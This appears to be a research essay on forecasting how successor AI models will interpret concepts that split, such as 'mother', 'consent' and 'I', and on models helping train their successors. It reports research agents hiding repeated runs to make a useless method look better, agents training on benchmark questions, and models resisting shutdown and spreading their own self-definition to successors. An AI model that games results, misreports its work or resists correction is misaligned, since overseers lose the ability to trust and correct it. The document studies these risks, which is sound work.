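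Ordinary borderline cases might also reveal some of these habits. A model that gives a lot of weight to a rule's purpose when deciding whether the rule applies to a guide dog may, when a concept splits, look for the new meaning that best serves the purpose. A model that tends to ask before acting may ask then too. But the purpose can split along with the concept. For example, a rule that a mother's property passes to her children may have served both to keep property in the bloodline and to bind children to the women who bore them. Nobody had to rank these aims while the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother.

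Given these arguments, a model's answers to borderline cases should help somewhat in predicting how it would handle a fragmented concept when general habits, such as caution or attention to purpose, decide the outcome. They should help very little when the outcome depends on how the model ranks features that had always occurred together.

### A test on text from before a split

Researchers could check this expectation now by training a model only on text written before a known split in a concept, then telling it what happened. "Mother" would be a good term to test. Until doctors could transfer a fertilised egg from one woman to another, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother. Now they can be different women, and courts and legislatures have differed on which one is the mother. English law treats the woman who gives birth as the mother. In 1993 the Supreme Court of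 California decided for the genetic mother in one dispute, because she had intended to raise the child.

The researchers would first train perhaps forty small models on text written before 1960, giving each a different mix of legal, medical, religious and popular writing so that their judgments vary. They would then ask each model about ordinary borderline cases, such as whether a mother's claims belong in any part to a wet nurse who has fed a child from birth, an aunt related to the child by blood, or a woman who adopted the child. From the answers, they would score how much weight each model puts on bodily care, ancestry and intention.

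The researchers would then reveal the new procedure to each model in a plain description, without later terms such as "surrogate" or any later verdict. They would ask which woman an old rule about mothers now refers to, repeating the question in many wordings and for several rules. A model could choose the woman who gave birth, the genetic mother, both or neither. It could also vary its answer with the rule's purpose, or say that someone else should decide. If judgments about borderline cases predict how models resolve the new case, models that favoured the wet nurse over the aunt should tend to choose the woman who gave birth.

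With forty models, two unrelated scores would typically show a correlation of about 0.16, positive or negative, by chance, so only a correlation above roughly 0.3 would be convincing. The borderline scores should also predict better than guessing that every model will give the most common answer. A second experiment could use the word "mass" and physics texts from before 1905. Comparing the results for "mother" and "mass" might show whether value terms are harder to predict than scientific ones.

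This test would be hard to run in practice. Much less text survives from before 1960 than the modern web contains, so the models would be weak, perhaps too weak in some cases to give meaningful answers about the procedure. Old books also reach researchers in later editions with modern introductions, and a few misdated pages could reveal the outcome to the models.

Hindsight is harder to remove. The researchers know that a child's birth mother and genetic mother can now be different women, so they would naturally choose wet nurses and aunts as their borderline cases. A forecaster in 1950 might have asked only about adoption and stepmothers. As a precaution, the researchers could have the old models write the borderline cases before anyone tells them about the split between birth and genes. If those cases predict the resolutions much less well than the researchers' own, most of the predictive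 power of the researchers' cases came from hindsight.

Cutting off the training data also removes every later split, including much of the knowledge that might make a successor's response predictable. The researchers could partly restore that knowledge by teaching half of the models about brain death and other later examples before revealing the split in "mother". If those models resolve the split differently from the other half, precedents affect the response, and predictions from a historical test without them will be wrong for a successor that knows many.

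Even a successful test would only show how a model handles a distinction that people could understand and that somebody explained to it in a paragraph. A successor may have to discover the distinction unaided, and perhaps explain it to the people whose rule it is applying. The test would also miss the case in which nothing matches the old category. To test that case, researchers would need something like the law about possession by spirits, and models trained on texts whose authors believed in spirits.

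## Do interpretive tendencies persist across model sizes and releases?

Each new model release is a rougher test of persistence, because it is a small version of the step from today's models to a successor. Few concepts fragment between one release and the next, so a tendency that disappears between releases probably won't persist over a longer step in which concepts do fragment.

### Closer to people on one measure, further away on another

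Two studies of how models change as they grow seem to contradict each other. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2026) found that larger models make moral choices more like people's, but *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) found that more capable models differ more from people.

Takemoto used the Moral Machine, an online experiment that collected 40 million decisions from people around the world about whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The dilemmas vary nine factors, such as the victims' ages, how many there are, and whether they are crossing the road legally. Each factor gets a number for how much it changes the chance of being spared. People as a whole therefore have nine numbers, each model has nine of its own, and the distance *D* between the two sets measures how much their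 choices differ. Across 75 model configurations, with between 0.27 billion and a trillion parameters, distance fell with size *S*:

*D* ∝ *S*⁻⁰·¹⁰.

A model ten times as large has 79% (10⁻⁰·¹) of the smaller model's distance, and a model a thousand times as large has about 50% (10⁻⁰·³). Halving the distance again would take another thousandfold increase in size.

Kirgis had 21 models read 116 short descriptions of behaviour and rate how wrong each behaviour was, from 0 to 4. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. Most of the behaviours violate a single "moral foundation", a type of moral concern such as care, fairness, loyalty or authority. Compared with a representative sample of Americans, the models were harsher on violations of care, fairness and liberty, and more lenient on violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity. At nearly every company,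 the larger and more recent models were further from the American average. Kirgis read this trend off a plot that compresses the ratings into two dimensions, so the trend is weaker evidence than Takemoto's fitted curve.

Both findings can be true, because the studies differ in what they measured, which models they tested and which people they compared the models with. Most people would rather save more lives than fewer, and humans rather than pets. A tiny model that only half understands a dilemma will choose almost at random, and so differ widely from people on both factors. Part of Takemoto's trend may therefore be due only to larger models understanding the question. Kirgis tested well-known models from six companies. Nearly all of these models could presumably understand a one-sentence vignette, so the remaining differences are more likely to be about values. Takemoto compared models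 with a worldwide average of internet volunteers, while Kirgis used a sample of Americans.

Kirgis suggests that loyalty often conflicts with honesty, which developers train for directly. A model could learn that five lives outweigh one, bringing its judgments closer to those of Moral Machine respondents, while its honesty training makes it more lenient toward the employee who jokes with competitors.

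### What a fitted average leaves out

Even a reliable trend in the average does little to predict how the next model will interpret one contested term. Size accounts for about half of the variation in Takemoto's distances (*R*² = 0.50, on logarithmic scales). After allowing for size and model family, a typical model still lies about 20% below the fitted curve or 25% above it. This scatter is as large as the effect of making a model ten times bigger, though the scatter seems to be smaller among the largest models.

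The distance also combines nine differences into one number, so it can shrink even when one of them grows. Suppose a model's weights differ from people's by 0.4 on age and 0.3 on legality, and match on the other seven. Its distance is √(0.4² + 0.3²) = 0.5. A model ten times as large gets age right, but its error on legality grows to 0.4, so its distance is 0.4, almost exactly what the trend predicts. Someone who used the trend to predict how the larger model would treat jaywalkers would have expected an improvement, but the larger model does worse.

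Forecasting is hard even when every question has a correct answer. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, studied five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. A model's overall ability to predict text improves smoothly with size, but its benchmark score depends on whether it gives the correct option more probability than each wrong option offered. For example, suppose a small model gives the correct option 30% and the three wrong ones 25%, 25% and 20%. If a larger model gives the correct option 40% but one wrong option 45%, it gets the question wrong, even though it gives the correct option more probability than the small model did.

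The same problem arises with a contested term like "death". A researcher might correctly predict that successors will assign the whole-brain reading a higher probability than today's models do, but the verdict would still depend on how much the probabilities of the circulatory and consciousness readings also rose.

### Firmer on rules, still moved by context

Language models of 2023 were often uncertain whether to keep a moral rule or break it for a good reason. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) gave 302 dilemmas from the earlier work that found this to 22 models, most of them newer. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped some hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. Nineteen of the 22 models kept the rule in most of the dilemmas, and at most companies the newer releases kept it more firmly than the older ones.

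The researchers then added context without changing the available actions. One version of the hostage case mentions that killing the leader could prevent further crimes, another describes the hostages' screams, and a third makes the hostages "your family". These additions made nearly every model more likely to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The shift was about as large in models that followed rules strictly as in models that didn't, so a release that looks stricter on the plain cases isn't necessarily steadier when the details are more vivid.

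The study has no control with an irrelevant added sentence, which matters because any distraction that made a rule-keeping model less certain would also make it more likely to break the rule. But models that broke rules in nearly half of the plain cases also shifted toward breaking them, and uncertainty alone would not explain that.

The direction of this effect persisted much more than its size or cause. Newer Llama and DeepSeek models responded more strongly to context than their predecessors, while newer OpenAI and Anthropic models responded less. Most models responded most to a mention of good consequences, whereas in a small survey of 132 people the largest shift came from making the victim a relative or friend. The 2023 models' uncertainty about rules did not persist in later releases, but a prediction that a good reason would weaken a rule would have been right for nearly all of them.

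### Less weight on autonomy

The priority a model gives to one value over another can also change between releases. In *The Constitutional Coverage Trilemma in AI Governance*, Mitic, Sedahmed and colleagues (2026) compared 22 model versions from six families. Each of their ten scenarios sets two of five values (safety, helpfulness, honesty, autonomy and equity) against each other. In one, a user with few savings has had a bad day at work and wants a resignation letter. The model can talk through the user's finances first, which counts as helpfulness, or write the letter as requested, which counts as respect for autonomy. The researchers presented each scenario in 21 wordings, with the options in both orders, and counted only the choices that stayed the same when the order was reversed. A value's weight is its share of the counted choices.

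In five of the six families, autonomy lost weight and equity gained weight between the oldest and newest versions. The weights add up to one, so a value can gain only if another loses. The table shows how often the oldest and newest versions chose autonomy in the four scenarios where it was an option. The low-stakes scenarios are the resignation letter and a satirical sketch, and the high-stakes ones are a long-range drone and a patient who wants to stop chemotherapy.

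| Family | Low stakes, oldest → newest | High stakes, oldest → newest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 33% → 28% | 10% → 14% |
| GPT | 23% → 0% | 17% → 0% |
| Gemini | 29% → 0% | 35% → 0% |
| Llama | 14% → 0% | 2% → 0% |
| DeepSeek | 67% → 3% | 0% → 5% |
| Grok | 31% → 33% | 0% → 41% |

Mitic and colleagues conclude that the decline in autonomy choices is concentrated in low-stakes cases, where safety gives little reason for it. The share of these choices fell by an average of 22 points in low-stakes cases and by less than one point in high-stakes ones. But the high-stakes average includes a fall of 35 points in Gemini and a rise of 41 in Grok. Without Grok, the average fall was 27 points in low-stakes cases and 9 points in high-stakes ones, so the decline was still larger when little was at stake, but it wasn't confined to those cases.

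The overall trend is fairly good evidence of a shared direction, but it has some weaknesses. Only 1.3% of random shuffles of the version order within each family produced trends as strong as the real ones. If every family counts equally, the figure rises to 18%, because two families have only two versions each and the result depends less on the six GPT versions. The study also tests "autonomy" through four particular stories, so its results may not apply to other situations. For example, a model that always discusses a user's savings before writing a resignation letter might still respect a patient's refusal to share medical scans.

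Newer models may also give more uniform answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, asked 106 models questions based on the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey, 150,000 times each. They plotted the answers on ten dimensions, each representing a basic value such as security or tradition. Across successive generations of GPT, Qwen and Llama, a model's answers became more tightly clustered, and the centre of the cluster moved.

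The reported figures make the tightening look less general. The spread of answers grew from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5. The GPT series in the plot starts with GPT-2, which OpenAI never trained to answer questions as an assistant, and much of the tightening may come from the contrast between GPT-2 and later models. A small spread also doesn't necessarily mean that a model's answers are close to people's. GPT-4.1 had one of the smallest spreads, but its average answer was nearly twice as far from the human average as a typical person's.

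For prediction, the movement of the centre matters more than the spread, because the next release may have an equally tight cluster somewhere else.

### More thinking in the same model

A successor will be a different model and will probably also spend more computation on each answer. Researchers can study the effect of added computation separately by turning a model's extended reasoning on or off. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave five models 100 moral scenarios three times in each mode and compared the majority verdicts. Reasoning length is measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

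| Model | Average reasoning length (tokens) | Verdicts that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2,639 | 9% |

Some of these flips are probably noise, because even without a change of mode, a model's three answers to the same scenario disagreed in up to 7% of scenarios. Reasoning more often changed the ethical theory a model said it was applying (in 9% to 19% of scenarios) than its verdict.

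The five models disagreed on 21 of the 100 scenarios when they answered instantly. With reasoning turned on, the average number of agreeing pairs of models on those scenarios rose from 5.4 to 6.7 out of ten. This rise may not mean that reasoning leads models toward a common answer, because Madur selected these scenarios for disagreement, and cases selected that way tend to show less of it on any second test. Likewise, agreement could only stay the same or fall on the 79 scenarios where all five models had agreed, and on four of those, one model disagreed once reasoning was on. Madur also acknowledges that the rise in agreement on the 21 scenarios would not remain statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons in the study.

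Other evidence suggests that extra reasoning has a modest effect on capable models. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan found no detectable effect of reasoning effort in three of the five models they tested. Takemoto's fitted equation implies that extended reasoning brings a model with one billion parameters about 30% closer to people, but a model with 100 billion only about 9% closer.

This is some evidence that today's verdicts will last, but it covers only part of what will change. Madur mostly used light reasoning settings, and many of the scenarios were classics such as the trolley problem, on which a model may repeat the usual answer. Extra thinking also only helps a model use what it already knows, so a successor with better knowledge of physiology might draw a distinction that today's model would not reach however long it thought.

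### Capability or training choices?

A new release may answer differently from its predecessor because it is more capable or because its developer trained it toward different answers. Forecasters need to know which, because a change caused by greater capability should also appear in other developers' models as they improve, while one caused by a training choice will last only as long as the developer keeps making that choice.

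Comparing one release with the next usually can't separate the effect of model size from the effect of the training recipe, because both change at once. Suppose a developer replaces a small model with a large one and also adopts a new training recipe, and the share of hard cases in which the model follows a rule's purpose rises from 40% to 61%. To explain the rise, someone would have to train two more models, a small one with the new recipe and a large one with the old recipe.

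| | Old recipe | New recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 55% |
| Large model | 46% | 61% |

In this invented example, size adds 6 points and the recipe adds 15. Outsiders normally see only the 40% and the 61%, so they might attribute the whole rise to capability.

When a developer publishes a model's parameters, others can train it further, which lets researchers compare the effects of different later training. Sauter and Schirmer tested three versions of the same seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. They compared how much each added piece of context changed a model's responses with how much it changed people's. For emotional details, the correlation with people was about zero for Mistral's own version, 0.22 for Zephyr and 0.61 for OpenHermes. Each figure rests on only 20 scenarios, so the exact values are unreliable. But the three versions had the same size and initial training,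 so any real difference must come from what their developers did afterwards.

Zhang and colleagues found something similar when they compared models before and after instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests. Instruction tuning moved the average answer almost directly toward the human average in Qwen models, but in a considerably different direction in early Llama models. The models Kirgis studied also clustered by company, as one would expect if companies' training choices affect moral judgments.

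Takemoto's study provides the best evidence that capability has an effect. Once the analysis included size and model family, a model's release date didn't help predict how closely it matched people, so better training methods don't seem to have helped much by themselves. However, 95% of the models came out in 2024 or 2025, which leaves little time for methods to change. Larger models also tend to have bigger budgets and more careful training, and the sizes of the proprietary models are outside estimates.

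The decline of autonomy is harder to classify. It occurred at several competing companies, as it might if growing capability caused it, but Grok presumably became more capable too and moved the other way. Mitic and colleagues suggest that regulation, benchmarks and fear of bad publicity may push rival developers in the same direction, though their data can't show which of these matters.

The most plausible interpretation is that greater capability mainly helps a model understand the question, while training has more influence over which value it prioritizes when two conflict. If so, predicting how successors will apply "consent" partly means predicting what their developers will want. Developers can predict this better than outsiders can, at least until earlier models do much of the training.

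### Testing a forecast on the next release

A forecasting method can be useful even if nobody knows why it works. Researchers can check whether it works by backtesting it, which means using it to predict a change that has already happened and comparing the prediction with the result.

In *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, published by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Chan proposes a similar exercise for a single model. Someone studies the results of an initial set of tests and predicts the results of a second set without running it. A judge then scores the predictions, perhaps comparing them with those of a control group that knows only basic facts such as the model's size. Predictors who do no better than the control group probably don't understand how the model's behaviour generalises.

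The same procedure could cover a change of model. The researchers would record one release's verdicts on a few hundred vignettes, each in many wordings, and write down a probability for each verdict of the next release. Ideally they would freeze this forecast before the next release came out, because a forecaster who has already used the newer model can't forget how it behaves. They would then give the newer model the same vignettes and score the forecast. Chan worries that a developer might cheat by secretly running the second set of tests. The developer's staff could do this even before the release, when outsiders don't have access to the model.

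Accuracy means little without a baseline to compare it with. Suppose a forecast gets 88 of 100 verdicts right. That sounds impressive, but simply predicting that the new model will repeat the old one's verdicts gets 85 right. A common measure of skill compares the errors:

skill = 1 − (forecast's errors ÷ baseline's errors) = 1 − 12/15 = 20%.

Even this advantage may be luck. If the forecast alone was right on 8 vignettes and the baseline alone was right on 5, deciding those 13 by coin toss would give the forecast at least as large a lead 29% of the time. The researchers should report the hard vignettes separately, because almost any method will get the easy ones right. They should also penalise confident mistakes more than hesitant ones, for instance by squaring the difference between the probability forecast for a verdict and the outcome (1 if the model gave that verdict, 0 if it didn't).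 A forecaster who gave 90% to the wrong verdict would then lose 0.81 points, and one who gave it 60% would lose 0.36.

Data from Mitic and colleagues allow a small backtest of forecasting methods. Autonomy had 16.0% of the weight in an early Claude Opus model and 1.1% in Claude Opus 4.1. A forecast for Claude Opus 4.6 could have extended the decline to zero, assumed no change from 1.1%, or averaged the two earlier figures to get 8.6%. The actual weight was 9.5%, so the average was nearly right and extending the decline was the least accurate. In the GPT family, autonomy had about 7.5% of the weight in two early versions but none in GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.2, averaging the earlier figures would have given a forecast that was too high, while assuming no change would have been exactly right.

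Two changes of model are too few to show which method is better, and collecting enough of them is the main practical difficulty. Adding vignettes makes the result for each change more precise but doesn't increase the number of changes. The 22 versions in this study provide only 16 steps from one version to the next, and those steps are not fully independent if developers respond to the same pressures.

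Chan lists other reasons for doubt. People may turn out to be bad at predicting test results in general, which would be worth knowing but would leave little reason to repeat the exercise. Running more tests on the model may also be simpler than scoring predictions about it. That objection is weaker for a successor that doesn't exist yet, which can't be tested.

Researchers could make a backtest more like predicting a distant successor by skipping releases. If a method predicts 90% of hard verdicts one release ahead, 80% two ahead and 70% three ahead, it would be unwise to rely on it for a system ten releases away. They could also include terms whose use changed after the older model's training data ended but before the newer model's did, for example because a court divided an old legal category. There may be only a few such terms between any two releases, but they would show whether a method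 that works on ordinary cases also works when a concept has started to fragment.

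## What changes when models help to train their successors?

Developers have started to change how they make models, so a forecasting method that worked on past releases may fail. People used to write most of the examples and tests that shape a model, but earlier models now write many of them, and each of these models interprets words like "consent" in its own way.

### How much of the work models already do

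OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour workdays per human workday. These hours are a better measure of the agents' effort than of their influence, because people at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output, and people intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

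Other reports describe models as more involved in the decisions. The technology news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol handled the later stages of training (post-training) for a smaller model, Luna, from a fairly vague prompt. It also reports Anthropic's June 2026 statement that people made less than a tenth of the decisions about direction. The two companies may be counting different things, because choosing the next experiment and choosing which model to build are both decisions about direction.

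Models are weaker at inventing training methods. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports a test in which the research group Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a post-training technique. Epoch compared the results with a technique that people had recently invented and neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol's technique achieved 35% of the human technique's gain on a generous count, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance. Two newer models still did not fully solve the task, although they had probably seen the paper on the human technique in training. The test covers only one technique, and Owen and Bye stress that progress has been exceptionally fast. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment,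 Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities are becoming harder to measure.

The agents' reports were misleading as well. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would make a useless method look better. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A developer who asked such an agent whether a new training method had changed how a model interprets "consent" might get an answer that is misleading in the same way.

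In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research projects, but the projects' original authors rejected both resulting papers. So models do a lot of AI research but direct little of it. They can still pass on an interpretation to their successors, because much of what a successor learns about a word comes from work that looks routine.

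### Where an earlier model's reading gets in

Suppose a constitution requires agents to obtain consent before sharing personal data, and an earlier model interprets this to include consent from an AI delegate that the person has authorised. This interpretation could reach a successor through at least four jobs the earlier model might do in training it.

| The earlier model's job | How its reading reaches the successor | What would reveal it |
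|---|---|---|
| Writing examples | in sample dialogues, the assistant accepts a delegate's yes | reading the few samples that involve delegates |
| Grading answers | replies that insist on contacting the person get lower marks | having people grade the same replies |
| Revising the constitution | it proposes adding "or an authorised representative" | reading the new sentence |
| Choosing training methods | it picks the method that scores best on a test where a delegate's yes counts as correct | checking the test's answer key |

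A change to the constitution is the easiest to catch, because people can read it and argue about it. A change in grading is probably the hardest, because a grader may produce millions of grades with no written account of the interpretation behind them.

Models already do all of these jobs. Constitutional AI, a method that Anthropic researchers published in 2022, trains models on AI-generated feedback about whether answers follow written principles. Anthropic has also built teams of Claude agents that propose and test methods for aligning AI. An agent that chooses methods may favor those that score well on a test over those that achieve the test's purpose. *ImportAI 449* describes a benchmark in which agents had to train other models, and some agents used the benchmark's own questions as training data.

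Giving one model several of these jobs can turn a slight leaning into a firm rule. Suppose a model writes examples that accept the delegate's yes 60% of the time. It then grades them with the same leaning, approving 60% of the examples that accept the yes and 40% of those that don't. Among the examples it keeps, the share that accept the yes is

0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) ≈ 69%.

If a successor learns that 69% leaning and then does both jobs itself, the share rises to 84% in the next generation and 96% in the one after. This happens even though nobody decided that delegates can consent and the first model was close to undecided. A grader from another developer would weaken the effect, since models often interpret the same rule differently, but it would add its own leaning. Models' interpretations can also reach successors through published studies of their answers, which no single developer controls.

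### Six models rewrite their own prompts

A model's own system prompt is the easiest thing for it to revise. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) gave six models released between 2024 and 2025 the tools to revise theirs repeatedly. Each run started from an empty prompt. The model drafted a new one, tried it out in conversations, and either adopted it and began another round or declared that it was finished. Each model did three runs with instructions to make itself better, three with instructions to make itself happier, and three with no goal, for a total of 54 runs. Most had a limit of 20 rounds, but Stroganov let one GPT-4o run continue to 101.

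Honesty, clarity and curiosity appeared as values in at least five of each model's nine runs, starting with the first prompt the model adopted, but the wording around them kept changing. In a typical round when GPT-4o was trying to improve itself, about 30% of the distinct words in its prompt were new. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight: "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." In 22 of the 54 runs, a prompt at some point lost all the words about honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty that an earlier version had contained.

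Stroganov warns against concluding that values survive self-modification even when words don't, because the study measures the prompts' content, not the models' behavior. The models' weights (their parameters) also didn't change during a run. When Stroganov asked five of the models about their values without any self-written prompt, each model's final prompts were closer to its own answers than to those of the other models. The unchanged weights probably kept producing the same values. A self-trained successor would have new weights, so it would lack this source of stability.

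Stroganov's way of counting honesty could also hide the kind of change that matters here. GPT-4o rarely used the word "honest", so Stroganov counted its talk of accuracy and transparency as honesty. That is reasonable in a search for common themes, but an assistant can say only accurate things and still mislead someone by staying silent. If a model's value had narrowed from not misleading people to not stating falsehoods, Stroganov would have counted both as honesty.

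The models were also poor judges of their own revisions. In blind comparisons, each model chose between answers written under an old prompt and under its replacement. GPT-4o had no reliable preference in any of 20 comparisons, though it had confidently described its revisions as progress. GPT-5.1 preferred the older prompt's answer in eight of 18 comparisons and the newer prompt's in three. A model that helps to revise a constitution might be just as confident about a change that does nothing or makes the document worse.

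### Values that turn into advice

*Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (Liang, Waldner and Miikkulainen, 2026) assigned values to its agents, whereas Stroganov's models wrote their own from scratch. The agents ran Claude Opus 5 and improved a program over 15 sessions. The study used four value statements and two controls, one with no values and one with irrelevant text. The "openness" statement was an instruction to prefer bold changes, and its opposite, "conservation", was an instruction to reuse proven approaches.

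On one programming-contest problem, Liang and colleagues also let the agents edit their values after each session. With fixed values, average final scores ranged from 511,544 for conservation to 571,927 for openness. With editable values, they ranged from 536,851 to 557,242, a spread about a third as wide.

The spread of scores narrowed, but that doesn't show that the values themselves converged. A preliminary reading found that the statements tended to grow to several times their original length and that most became highly specific to the task. Agents that began with opposite values may have ended up with similar advice about the contest problem, or they may have kept their differences, which mattered less beside the new advice. Also, only the changes for openness and conservation were statistically significant, and neither would quite pass a strict correction for testing six conditions.

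Still, the result suggests that values could drift when an agent is allowed to edit them while pursuing a score, because it has a reason to replace them with whatever raises the score. If the clinic's agent could edit its instructions on consent, they might slowly become instructions for getting people to agree quickly.

### What changing the meaning of "I" did

When a language model uses the word "I", it can already refer to several things. A person's body, memories and plans normally stay together, but a developer can delete a model's weights, end the running process, retire the whole family of models, or replace a model's goal or its preferences, each without changing the rest. Whether any of these ends the model depends on what "I" refers to.

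In *The Role of Self-Concept in Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open models on each of five definitions of "I", producing 25 versions. Each definition came as 1,200 short questions and answers. One set taught the model that it is a particular file of weights and ends when no copy of that file exists. The data contained only declarative statements, with no preferences, intentions or value judgments.

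The versions then faced several choices. In one scenario, a maintainer proposed ending one of the five things while keeping everything else. In another, the model had built a more capable successor. The model could train the successor as its own continuation, place it under the model's authority, or have it follow the human operator. In a third, the model prepared a successor's training data from six groups of examples, each teaching a different definition of "I", and could increase one group's share to half of the data.

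| What "I" refers to | Change in rejecting the end of that thing | Says an identical copy is itself | Makes the successor its continuation | Raises the share of its own definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained models | (baseline) | under 1% | 4% | (has none) |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 11% | 77% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% | 10% | 69% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 48% | 88% |
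| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 44% | 77% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 43% | 67% |

The training did not make the models more protective in general. When the proposal concerned something other than what a version identified with, 14 of the 20 average changes were toward accepting it. Versions that identified with their weights became more willing to be shut down if an identical copy would replace them, and much less willing if an unrelated model would.

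Hao and Ho's study is unusually close evidence about successors. Most vignette studies change the case and leave the model's definition alone. Hao and Ho changed the definition of a term that could already mean several things, and the models' choices changed with it, including choices about what a successor would learn. Untrained models already rejected some proposals to end parts of themselves. Training taught them which part counted, which presumably redirected that existing attitude to the part it specified. A rule against helping to cause a death might work the same way. A successor could keep the rule but act quite differently because it had inherited another definition of "death".

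But the scenarios were hypothetical: the models picked from a list of options, had no tools, and never built a successor. Hao and Ho did not test whether the choices would carry over to real work, and what agents do can differ from what they say they would do. Their claim that the models made the successor their continuation against the operator's instruction seems too strong, because the scenario itself offered that option. They also trained each version only once, so some of the differences between definitions may be due to chance.

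They also argue, with less support, that the models wanted the successor to be them, not merely to share their beliefs. In another scenario, the versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences let the successor keep that thing at least 94% of the time. But untrained models let it keep their preferences 98% of the time, so the new definitions can't explain much of this result.

Models also did much of the work on the study. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the answers that taught the definitions, and Claude Opus 5 removed any that implied a preference or a value judgment. Claude Fable 5.1 helped design the scenarios, and a DeepSeek model labelled the decisions. If Opus 5 interprets "value judgment" narrowly, it may have left some value judgments in the training data. Hao and Ho checked the DeepSeek model's labels against other methods and found at least 99% agreement. A developer could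 check its own AI graders the same way.

### What a shared text can hold in place

A developer can try to keep interpretations consistent by giving every generation of models the same document. Anthropic acknowledges that the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 leaves many questions open. Where a passage needs interpreting, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the interpretation that makes the document most coherent, judging by the text, Anthropic's explanations and views on particular cases, and Claude's understanding of the company's wider intentions. Anthropic also expects to revise the document and to find parts of it mistaken in retrospect, and it asks Claude models for feedback. When Claude helps to develop other models, Anthropic wants it to shape them only as its instructions and the intentions behind them allow, and not to preserve its own traits.

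That last rule forbids roughly what Hao and Ho's models did when they favoured their own definitions. Their experiment can't show whether the rule would work, because it tested other developers' models in scenarios that had no such rule.

A text of this kind limits drift in how models interpret concepts because it stays the same while the models change. A successor trained on slanted examples can still compare them with the text, and so can its developers. It also helps when the text explains why a concept matters. If a constitution explains that consent protects people's control over their own affairs, it is hard to defend counting a delegate's yes as consent when the delegate's owner has never heard of the study.

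But each generation has to judge which interpretation is most coherent, and once a concept has fragmented, several may be equally coherent. A constitution can coherently use "consent" to mean only a person's own agreement, or it can coherently count an authorised delegate's agreement as well. The examples that an earlier model wrote may determine which reading its successor defaults to. Revising the constitution makes it an even weaker anchor. If an earlier model's feedback leads the developer to add "or an authorised representative", later generations will compare themselves with a text that already contains that model's reading.

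Leaving a word undefined doesn't avoid the problem. Hao and Ho point out that Anthropic's constitution leaves open what Claude itself is, and argue that a model will acquire some boundary for "I" in training anyway. A model will presumably acquire one for "consent" too, even if the word is left undefined.

### Ten generations of drift

Small changes in how models interpret a concept can add up over generations if nothing corrects them. As an invented example, suppose the original model accepts a delegate's yes in 40% of a fixed set of hard cases, and each generation of self-training raises that figure by 2 percentage points. After ten generations, the successor accepts the yes in 60% of those cases.

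Now suppose that each generation also corrects a quarter of the gap it inherits, perhaps because people compare its answers with the original ones. If *g* is the current gap, the next one is

*g* − 0.25*g* + 2.

The gap stops growing at 2 / 0.25 = 8 points, where the correction equals the new shift. From then on, each successor accepts the yes in 48% of cases. The shifts might also vary in direction and partly cancel, so the table includes the typical size of the gap when each shift is equally likely to go up or down.

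| Generations | Same direction, no correction | Same direction, a quarter corrected | Random direction, no correction | Random direction, a quarter corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.6 | 3.5 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.1 | 4.5 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 6.3 | 3.0 |

A correction limits drift only if it responds to the whole accumulated gap. If each generation compares itself only with its immediate predecessor, it measures a gap of 2 points and corrects half a point. The reading still moves 15 points in ten generations and never levels off. The correction is also weaker if a model compares itself with the constitution but its interpretation of the constitution has drifted. If that drift hides half of the gap, the correction falls from a quarter of the gap to an eighth, and the gap levels off at 16 points instead of 8.

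A developer trying to find out which possibility applies would need to know whether successive shifts go in the same direction and whether the gap grows more slowly as it gets larger. Answering either question requires a fixed set of cases with verdicts that no later model has revised. The existing evidence is mixed. Stroganov's unchanged weights acted like a strong correction, whereas Hao and Ho's models would have reinforced their own definitions. Most families of commercial models have given less weight to autonomy over successive releases, so shifts may well go in the same direction.

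Watching real generations would be slow, because after three the gaps with and without correction differ by only 1.4 points, less than the sampling error of about 1.5 points with 1,000 cases. Researchers could get a result sooner by planting a gap. They could train a small model to accept the delegate's yes in 60% of cases instead of 40%, let it write and grade a successor's training data in the usual way, and test the successor. The successor should accept the yes in 62% of cases if the drift is uncorrected, and in 57% if a quarter of the gap is corrected. If the leaning reinforces itself, as when one model both writes and grades, the rate could be near 69%. The main risk is that a planted reading might be shallower than one acquired over a whole course of training. It would then fade more easily, and the researchers would overestimate the correction.
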